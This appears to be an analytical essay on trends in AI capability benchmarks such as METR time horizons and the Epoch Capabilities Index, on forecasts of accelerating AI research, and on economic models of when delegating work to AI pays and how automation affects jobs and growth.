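The choice of tasks accounts for some of these differences. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older set of tasks and 89 days with the new set, on largely the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The evidence for rapid exponential growth on these tasks is therefore strong, but the exact rate is uncertain.

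The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates a capability $C$ for each model, and a difficulty $D$ and slope $a$ for each benchmark, that together best predict the scores:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Epoch AI's index can compare a new model tested on a hard benchmark with an old model tested on an easy one, because many models have been tested on several benchmarks. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161.3. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a score of 161 doesn't mean a model is 7% more capable than one that scores 150.

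ECI's linear rise is compatible with the exponential rise in METR's horizon, because about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's sample. With ECI rising 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.0 to 4.3 months. This matches the later readings but doesn't independently confirm them, because the five-point rule comes from METR's measurements.

### Why a percentage score flattens

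A percentage can't exceed 100, so a benchmark score must eventually level off even if the model keeps improving at the same rate. On METR's tasks, each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. If the horizon doubles every four months, the success rate on one-hour tasks develops like this:

| Months | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
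| Time horizon | 3.75 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 8% | 23% | 50% | 77% | 92% | 97% |

The horizon grew steadily throughout, but someone who saw only the success rates might conclude that progress took off after month 8 and stalled after month 32.

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no ceiling, because tasks can always be longer. It may not keep growing, though, and researchers can't measure it reliably beyond their longest tasks. It also makes sense only where longer tasks are harder. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and still answered 67.4% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The price of a freelance programming job, another possible measure of size, didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.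 A percentage score is more informative in such cases.

### Growth in different domains

In a 2025 comparison, METR estimated time horizons from published benchmark scores and the time people need for the tasks. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

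The computer-use result shows that a large gap can be only a delay. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. The gap in driving, by contrast, grows every year.

A short horizon can also have a narrow cause. The designers of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people scored about 73% on the benchmark and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best systems of the time scored just over 40%. Models could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read, according to the same essay.

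METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, it studied few domains with short horizons, and in several cases it had only overall scores, so it had to assume how quickly success falls with task length. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that were mostly missing from the benchmarks. METR suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in areas that are about to improve, which would make progress look more uniform than it is. In its current guidance, METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude".

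### How much one general factor explains

If abilities were independent, a model's score on one benchmark would reveal nothing about its score on another. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested this with factor analysis, a method that looks for hidden quantities behind correlated scores. They used the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor was enough. In such an analysis, model $m$'s standardised score on benchmark $b$ is

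$$s_{mb} = \lambda_b\, g_m + \varepsilon_{mb}$$

where $g_m$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_b$ (the loading) is how closely the benchmark follows it, and the residual $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is everything else. The squared loading is the share of variation that general ability explains. It is 89% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, and 75% on average.

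The remaining 25% of the variance is still substantial. Its square root is 0.5, so a model's score typically differs from the prediction by half the standard deviation across all models. The 156 models also cover a very wide range of ability. If the standard deviation of general ability were only a third as large among the leading models, but their residuals were just as large, general ability would explain $0.083/(0.083+0.25) = 25\%$ of the variation among them, instead of 75%. A general factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which leading model is best at a given task.

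Abilities that share a strong general factor can also grow at different rates. In the example of programming and driving, the two horizons are perfectly correlated on a logarithmic scale, but one doubles five times as often as the other.

The ten benchmarks include tests of coding, mathematics and science, but none of vision or robotics. Haznitrama and colleagues chose them partly because more than 100 models had results on each. They also gave ten models from 2025 or earlier tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model sees a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing and picks the missing shape from eight options. People average 81%. GPT-5 scored 28%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, and Qwen3-VL-235B, a weaker model on most other tests, scored 49%.

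Scores on this image test correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. Another test gives clearer evidence that the residuals include a weakness in vision. A model had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. In the harder version, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored a perfect 1.00 when they received the boxes as text, but 0.63 and 0.79 with images. The rules were the same, so a failure to understand how to search can't explain the difference.

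These models are about a year old, but large residuals still occur. In one extreme example, Inkling 2 Small solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but did very badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Whether weak spots catch up

Repeated tests of simple tasks show how quickly some well-known weaknesses have shrunk:

| Task | First score | Latest score | Human baseline | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
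| Reading analogue clocks | 13.3% (September 2025) | 66.7% (September 2026) | 90.7% | 12 |
| Finding mistakes in half-built furniture | 28% (November 2025) | 80% (September 2026) | Not reported | 10 |
| Everyday trick questions (SimpleBench) | 41.7% (September 2024) | 81.9% (June 2026) | 83.7% | 21 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Under 5% (March 2025) | At least 81.7% (November 2026) | 62% of attempts | 20 |
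| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, standard harness) | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% (December 2026) | About 48% on the public games | 9 |
| Working out what a scene implies | 23.5% (Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026) | 44.6% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) | 93.1% | 4 |
| Short robot tasks in simulation (RLBench) | 48% (2022) | 89.4% (AI Index 2026) | Not reported | About 48 |
| Longest list counted reliably | 627 items (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 132 items (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | Not measured | 14 |
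| Tracing ropes and similar visual tasks | 10.6% (July 2026) | No later result | 96.1% | – |

Models used tools for the furniture results but not for those on scenes, counting and ropes. The early ARC-AGI-2 score and the human baseline come from Margondai and colleagues. People solved the puzzles in 62% of 13,405 attempts.

Comparing these gains in percentage points would be misleading, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 45% to 50% cuts them by only about a tenth. Comparing the odds of a right answer avoids most of this problem. Those odds grew about 13-fold in a year for clocks and at a rate of 16-fold a year for furniture, but only about 3-fold a year for SimpleBench and less than 2-fold a year for RLBench.

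GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is an example of a hard task. Margondai and colleagues report an expert score of 65% on it. The best model scored 39% in late 2023, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, so the odds of a correct answer grew about 9-fold a year. Clock reading and furniture inspection have therefore improved at least as fast as graduate-level science did during that period of rapid progress. But the rates for simple tasks vary widely, and counting got worse in the Claude Opus line, so weak spots do not always catch up.

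The evidence is also biased in both directions. Once the best models have solved a test, researchers replace it with one that models fail. The tests in use therefore always show models failing, however many earlier weaknesses have disappeared. Lists of improvements tend to overstate progress, because the benchmarks that attract developers' attention are more likely both to have new results and to be targeted in training.

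The way researchers choose questions can make benchmark scores rise when models haven't improved. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 500 or so that it gets wrong. The model scores zero when the benchmark launches, but if it tries the same questions again, it will get about half of them right. This may explain part of the early gains on any benchmark whose designers kept the questions that leading models failed.

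### Whether growth is speeding up

METR's prediction that horizons would keep growing exponentially has held so far, but its seven-month doubling time was too long. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on the current tasks. Over the next nine months, doubling every seven months would have raised that to 146 minutes, and doubling every four months to 285. METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, with an interval of 170 to 729. Epoch AI's steadier trend has also held. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 160.6 for late April 2026, close to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3.

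The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially as AI systems speed up AI research. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, that research produces better systems, which speed up research further.

The scenario's early forecasts were too fast. In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread from summer 2025, one participant noted that the scenario's accelerating line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. He doubted that any model that year would do eight times better, and none did. However, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so on this measure the forecast was only a few months late.

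The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of ECI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Steady growth on this index corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, so this speedup means that horizons grew faster than exponentially.

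METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This also surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

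The 1.9 figure is not settled. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The data from public models alone also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Thezvi argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but the public can't test those models. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

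Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI, in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even people who take the possibility seriously disagree about this. *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in thezvi, puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

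Naam argues that records of real work show no such acceleration. He estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on research tasks that would take a person up to about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are over 100 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

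Much of this gap may come from how people measure task length. Experts who know a project well can be up to ten times faster than the contractors METR timed. That alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The 80% requirement also produces much shorter times than a 50% requirement would. Extending the trend in OpenAI's success rates on two- to eight-hour tasks gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of over two hours.

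The slow growth supports Naam's argument more than the size of the gap does. If horizons on real work doubled as often as those on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 20 months, but the delay keeps getting longer if they grow more slowly. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to show which is happening, and researchers may give agents harder requests as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam makes no dated forecast, but his argument would look much weaker if OpenAI's 80% horizon doubled several times in the coming year.

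### What the sceptics predicted

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that larger networks and more data wouldn't produce reliable reasoning, and that AI also needed explicit symbols and rules. Nearly every measure of ability has risen enormously since then, so the prediction in the title failed. His proposed remedy has held up better, since agents that write and run code combine a network with explicit rules, and models without such tools still make elementary mistakes.

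Yann LeCun also made a prediction that failed. He said in a 2022 interview that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could soon answer questions about this correctly. That year he and the philosopher Jacob Browning also wrote, as quoted in The Yale Review, that a system "trained on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. Progress since then neither confirms nor refutes this broader claim, because leading models now learn from images and the results of their own attempts as well as from text.

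Melanie Mitchell argues that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in practice. Her example is GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The best reply is that newer models have also improved on private tests and on problems written after their training. She was right that strange failures would persist, since people keep finding new ones, but several specific failures have largely disappeared.

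Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that its effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity did. Rapid growth in horizons doesn't contradict this, because organisations can take years to change how they work. A more serious challenge is that AI companies can use their own models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere may not hold back AI research. Their warning that easily measured tasks make AI look more capable than it is has held up well. The models' poor results on METR's new open-ended tasks are consistent with it, and didn't surprise Kapoor, according to Newsroom America.

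Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that recent gains have depended on companies multiplying the computing power they use for training and for answering questions, and that they can't keep multiplying their spending. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence against him, since METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR said that its view had changed several times during the work and that it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Ord has already given up one model, the constant hazard rate. His forecast can't be checked until 2027, and then only if METR has enough long tasks to tell whether growth has slowed or models have outgrown the test.

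## What the gaps imply for forecasts of automation

People who forecast that AI will automate an occupation may mean that it will do some of the tasks, replace the workers, or raise output. A law firm could have AI draft every contract and still employ all its lawyers, because they also negotiate and advise clients. The firm could also replace some of its lawyers with AI without taking on more work.

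The most widely quoted figures are about tasks. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a 2023 study that estimated language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. A task counted as affected if a language model could halve the time it took. These estimates don't show how many workers would lose their jobs, which also depends on their other tasks and on demand. Suppose ten workers each make one calculator a day, and a new tool lets each of them make ten. The firm needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but it needs 20 if lower prices raise demand to 200 a day.

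### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a task takes a person $h$ minutes. An AI attempt costs $a$ minutes, including the time to write the request, and checking the result costs $v$ minutes. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the person redoes every failure by hand, delegating costs $a+v+(1-p)h$ on average. This is less than $h$ if

$$p > \frac{a+v}{h}$$

For a one-hour task with $a=1$, the threshold is 27% if checking takes 15 minutes and 85% if it takes 50 minutes. A model that succeeds half the time is therefore worth using on a task that is quick to check, such as a program with good tests, but wastes time on one where checking means redoing most of the work.

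*GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, makes this calculation in its appendix using measured review times. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task, so its threshold was $(109 + 4.5)/404 = 28\%$.

| | Share of tasks on which experts preferred its work | Speed-up, model's time only | Speed-up with review and redone work |
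|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 |

These models are more than a year old. GPT-5.5 later won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons. If every win or tie is usable and the other times stay the same, its speed-up would be 2.3. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that even a model that never failed would reach only 3.6, because someone still has to review everything. At GPT-5.5's success rate, halving the review time would raise the speed-up to 3.4, almost as much as eliminating all remaining failures.

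The calculation is too harsh in treating every output that lost to the expert's as worthless. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing outputs "acceptable but subpar", and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. But the calculation also omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could easily outweigh the time saved on everything else.

To include such costs, suppose the reviewer catches a share $d$ of the failures, and each one that gets through costs $c$ minutes to put right later. The threshold becomes

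$$p > 1-\frac{h-a-v}{dh+(1-d)c}$$

If the one-hour task takes 15 minutes to check, the reviewer catches 90% of failures, and each missed error loses ten hours, the threshold rises from 27% to 61%. If each missed error loses 100 hours, it rises to 93%. This assumes that people make no mistakes when they do the task by hand, so the true threshold is lower where they often make them.

Lijo works backwards to find how cheap a missed error has to be for the tool to pay. In the 2023 trial of consultants, those without AI took 37.7 minutes on the task outside GPT-4's abilities and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 attempts, so GPT-4 paid only if a wrong answer cost less than

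$$\frac{11.5}{0.245} \approx 47\ \text{minutes}$$

to find and undo. Few consulting mistakes are that cheap once a client has acted on them.

### Who checks, and how much

More reliable models don't necessarily reduce errors in finished work. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the AI's error rate checks less as the AI improves, so the share of finished work that contains an error stays the same until the AI is good enough to use unchecked. If the tolerable error rate is 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the AI has reached that point.

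The person who decides how carefully to check also may not be the one harmed by a missed error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against a personal penalty for failure, while the employer faces different consequences. The worker's best choice is nearly always to delegate every task of a given kind or none, so a tiny change in the AI or in the worker's ability to spot errors can reverse that choice. A worker who is bad at spotting errors may sensibly delegate and stop checking, even if the employer would have been better off without the AI.

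Lijo found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in an experiment with AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, some with a planted error, and could look up any of nine figures, each at a stated cost. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either all nine or none. When the true error rate was 30% but the prompt gave it as 3%, the model passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The experiment tested only one model, which was following the costs in its prompt, so it is not evidence about people.

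All these thresholds depend on the AI's success rate on the task, which is hard to know when its ability is uneven. In Gans's model, better AI and better information about where it fails reinforce each other as long as the AI is too unreliable to use blindly. Once it is reliable enough, knowing where it fails matters less.

### Weak links in a job

Suppose a job consists of ten steps of equal length, and AI makes nine of them ten times faster. The job then takes $0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19$ of its original time, so it is 5.3 times faster. The last step is a weak link, meaning that it can't be automated and therefore limits the gain from automating the others. The job can't be more than ten times faster, however fast the other nine steps become.

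| Speed-up of each automated step | Five steps automated | Nine steps automated | All ten automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1,000 |

If a job has ten equally long steps and AI automates nine of them, speeding up those nine from 10-fold to 1,000-fold doesn't even double the speed of the whole job. Automating the tenth step at 1,000-fold speed then makes the job about 100 times faster. Gains can therefore be slow for years and then sudden, even if the AI itself improves steadily.

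Quality can have a similar effect. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart because of one faulty seal, called an O-ring, and economists use the name for work in which one bad part ruins the whole. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply. Imas explains how this works. A worker divides the day equally among $n$ tasks and does each with quality $q$. Machines of quality $\theta$ then take over $k$ of the tasks, so the worker has $n/(n-k)$ times as long for each of the others and does them that much better. Output changes by the factor

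$$\left(\frac{\theta}{q}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{n}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

If machines take over five of ten tasks, the second part is $2^5 = 32$. Output then rises even if the machines' work is only slightly more than half as good as the worker's was. The worker becomes more valuable, and wages can rise.

If quality were the only consideration, the last task would be much harder to automate profitably. By then the worker spends the whole day on it and does it ten times as well as at the start, so a machine has to be that good to avoid lowering output. But automating it also saves the firm the entire wage. In Imas's example, automating one task would cost a firm $10 million. That investment is far more attractive if this is the only task left than if the firm would still need the worker for 19 others. One reader of the essay concluded that people in such jobs could become increasingly valuable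 until their jobs disappeared almost overnight.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up exposed tasks overstate how many people will lose their jobs. For the same reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Although AI can help with more tasks in a consultant's job, a long-haul driver's job consists mostly of one task. The model's weakest assumption is that twice the time gives twice the quality. A consultant who has ten hours for a client call instead of one will hardly do it ten times as well, so the benefit of concentrating on fewer tasks is probably smaller than the model implies.

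The gains from automation also depend on the order of the steps. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose AI is good at the first two and last two steps of a five-step process, while a person is slightly better at the middle one. If the person does the middle step, the work has to be handed over twice, so it may be cheaper to let the AI do all five. A firm whose automatable steps are next to each other can therefore gain more than one with the same number scattered through the process. The returns to better AI can also fall before they rise.

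Rearranging work around a new technology can take a long time. AT&T needed nearly a century to automate telephone switching, because almost every other part of its business had developed around the operators.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole US economy. The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Below 1, every task is essential. If AI performed a set of tasks in unlimited quantity, and those tasks now account for a share $s$ of GDP, output would grow by the factor

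$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of GDP. With $\sigma = 0.5$, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. With their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 19% (they print 18%). The gain depends heavily on $\sigma$, rising to 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75. The calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, but in reality many of the people whose work AI had taken over would move to those tasks and raise output there.

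Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over time, with automation and research speeding each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and modeled incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. They suggest that tasks such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night may need people for decades.

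If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 with a $\sigma$ of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. In the simulation based on historical patterns, economies with and without tasks that always need people look the same for about 75 years. Slow growth in the next decade would therefore be poor evidence about whether AI will eventually do everything.

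The historical estimates behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to judge which tasks had been automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that, across private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1.

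*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to economists taking weak links far more seriously than AI researchers do. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) instead disputes the timing, predicting that automation will come much earlier and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones had presented at the time. One can therefore accept that weak links matter and still expect very fast growth, if AI and robots remove them quickly.

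*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the final stage. In its model, the share of tasks done by people always shrinks slowly in the long run, following a power law. For example, if the share halved between years 10 and 20, it would take until year 40 to halve again. Particular jobs could still change suddenly, since different jobs can lose their last weak link at very different times.

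*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers, because producing something requires every step to work, while causing damage may require breaking only one. An AI that excels at software and little else would do little for growth, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### Extrapolating to an eight-hour task

A forecast of a specific ability is easier to check than a forecast of growth. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI model would achieve an 80% success rate, as measured by METR, on software tasks that take people eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median AI expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting) by 2028, and the median member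 of the public by 2037.

On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Getting from there to eight hours takes

$$\log_2\frac{480}{186} \approx 1.37\ \text{doublings}$$

At 4.2 months per doubling, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, this is 5.7 months. Other rates give other dates:

| Doubling time | Eight hours at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's estimate since 2024) | Early September 2026 |
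| 4.2 months | End of October 2026 |
| 196 days (METR's estimate since 2019) | End of January 2027 |
| 23 months | End of 2028, the superforecasters' median |
| 41 months | End of 2030, the experts' median |

For the experts' median forecast to be right, growth would therefore have to slow about tenfold. Most of the panel probably answered before METR's update, when the best horizon was 1.5 hours, but this explains only part of the difference. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years. These medians come from two separate questions, so no single expert may have held both views, but together they suggest that the panel expected a sharp slowdown after 2026.

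It is unclear whether any model has reached an 80% horizon of eight hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information on METR's November update. According to this account, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks doubles every 3.6 months. If the week is an 80% horizon, the models passed eight hours some time ago. If it is a 50% horizon, their 80% horizon may not have reached eight hours yet. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most 19% of its 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 9%. Applying those ratios to a 40-hour week gives an 80% horizon of between 3.7 and 7.8 hours.

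The extrapolation to October depends on several assumptions:

- The starting value of 3 hours and 6 minutes is accurate, although METR has few long tasks. Naam gives four hours for the same model, which would leave only one doubling to go.
- The doubling time stays constant and applies to the 80% horizon as well as the 50% horizon.
- A company releases a suitable model at the right time, because the record rises in steps and not smoothly.
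- Results from METR's new tasks are comparable with those from the old ones.

Passing the milestone would matter economically even though one task in five would still fail. By the simple formula, delegating an eight-hour task with an 80% success rate saves money if the attempt and the check together take less than 6.4 hours of a person's time. If they take 65 minutes and the reviewer catches 90% of failures, delegating saves money unless a missed error costs more than about 270 hours of a person's work. But this covers only software tasks with a clear test of success, and a programmer's working day isn't a single eight-hour task of that kind.

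### Why forecasts differ by decades

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. In early 2026, the project's headline median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and forecaster Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity (2026). The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

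The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are about two decades later than the AI Futures forecasts, but the milestone is much harder. To meet it, an AI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. More than half of the panel also has to agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after it is built.

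Physical work can't explain this gap, because the definition of AGI leaves it out. The main difference is that most code can be checked quickly, while work in management or law can take months to check. The two milestones could come close together if skill in coding carries over to such work, or decades apart if each field needs its own way of checking answers. The panel's medians also don show how wide its uncertainty is. Experts gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100.

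The AI Futures forecasts and Naam's slower view also differ over tasks that are hard to verify. Both sides accept that models do very well on tasks with automatic scoring. Naam points to the much shorter horizons on real requests at Google and OpenAI, and the models' poor results on METR's new tests of judgement support him. Newsroom America notes that choosing a new direction for research is one task whose success takes a long time to confirm. If that choice is a weak link, faster coding alone will not speed up AI research for long.

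The gap between METR's trend and the panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks has more to do with reliability. Those tasks can be checked and involve no physical work, so the panel must have expected success rates on long tasks to improve more slowly, or expected METR to have trouble measuring them.

Evidence from Anthropic is consistent with both a strong acceleration and weak links. In informal polls, its employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, Infobae reports, while METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If a 12-fold speed-up applied to 55% of the work and the rest went no faster, the whole would go about twice as fast. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI systems that fully run their own improvement less than a year away. Reaching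 that point would require the rest of the work to speed up too, and METR's researchers were told that AI mainly assisted Anthropic's staff instead of working autonomously.

Physical work is the most important factor in the disagreement between AI forecasters and growth economists. Even if AI did all cognitive work by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's static calculation would give a modest gain in GDP, because much of the remaining work is manual. Robots that could do household and building work would remove many of the remaining limits on output. Results on robotic grasping are therefore better evidence about economic growth than another high score in mathematics.

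### Evidence from firms and programmers

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of how AI affects working time, but they become outdated quickly. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 open-source issues and took 19% longer when they could use AI. Lijo reproduced that result from the public data and found that total working time rose by 24%. Since nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. In a follow-up late that year, nine returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, although METR warned that the choice of participants and tasks may have affected the result. The first trial also showed that people are poor judges of their own speed, since the programmers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

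Company records cover newer tools and more ordinary work. He and colleagues (2026) report that the number of pull requests (sets of code changes that programmers submit for review) doubled at one firm. This is good evidence that more code reached review there, but it can't show whether the changes were as useful as before or whether other firms would see the same increase.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found an increase of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, with no matching rise in downloads. Weak links would produce this pattern. If coding became 2.8 times faster but made up only 36% of the work behind a release, and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. The gap could also arise because programmers split their work into smaller pieces or put more into each release. Downloads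 are also an imperfect measure of value, since a better version of a program may have the same number of users.

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of surveyed companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

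Adoption rates show little about how much work AI does, because a firm can count as a user whether AI does most of its work or drafts an occasional email. AIgazine reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. That forecast is closer to measuring how much work AI does, but it wouldn't show how much faster people worked during the assisted hours. Profits are also an unreliable guide to output. If competing firms all adopt the same tools, most of the savings may go to customers through lower prices, and profits can stay flat while output rises.
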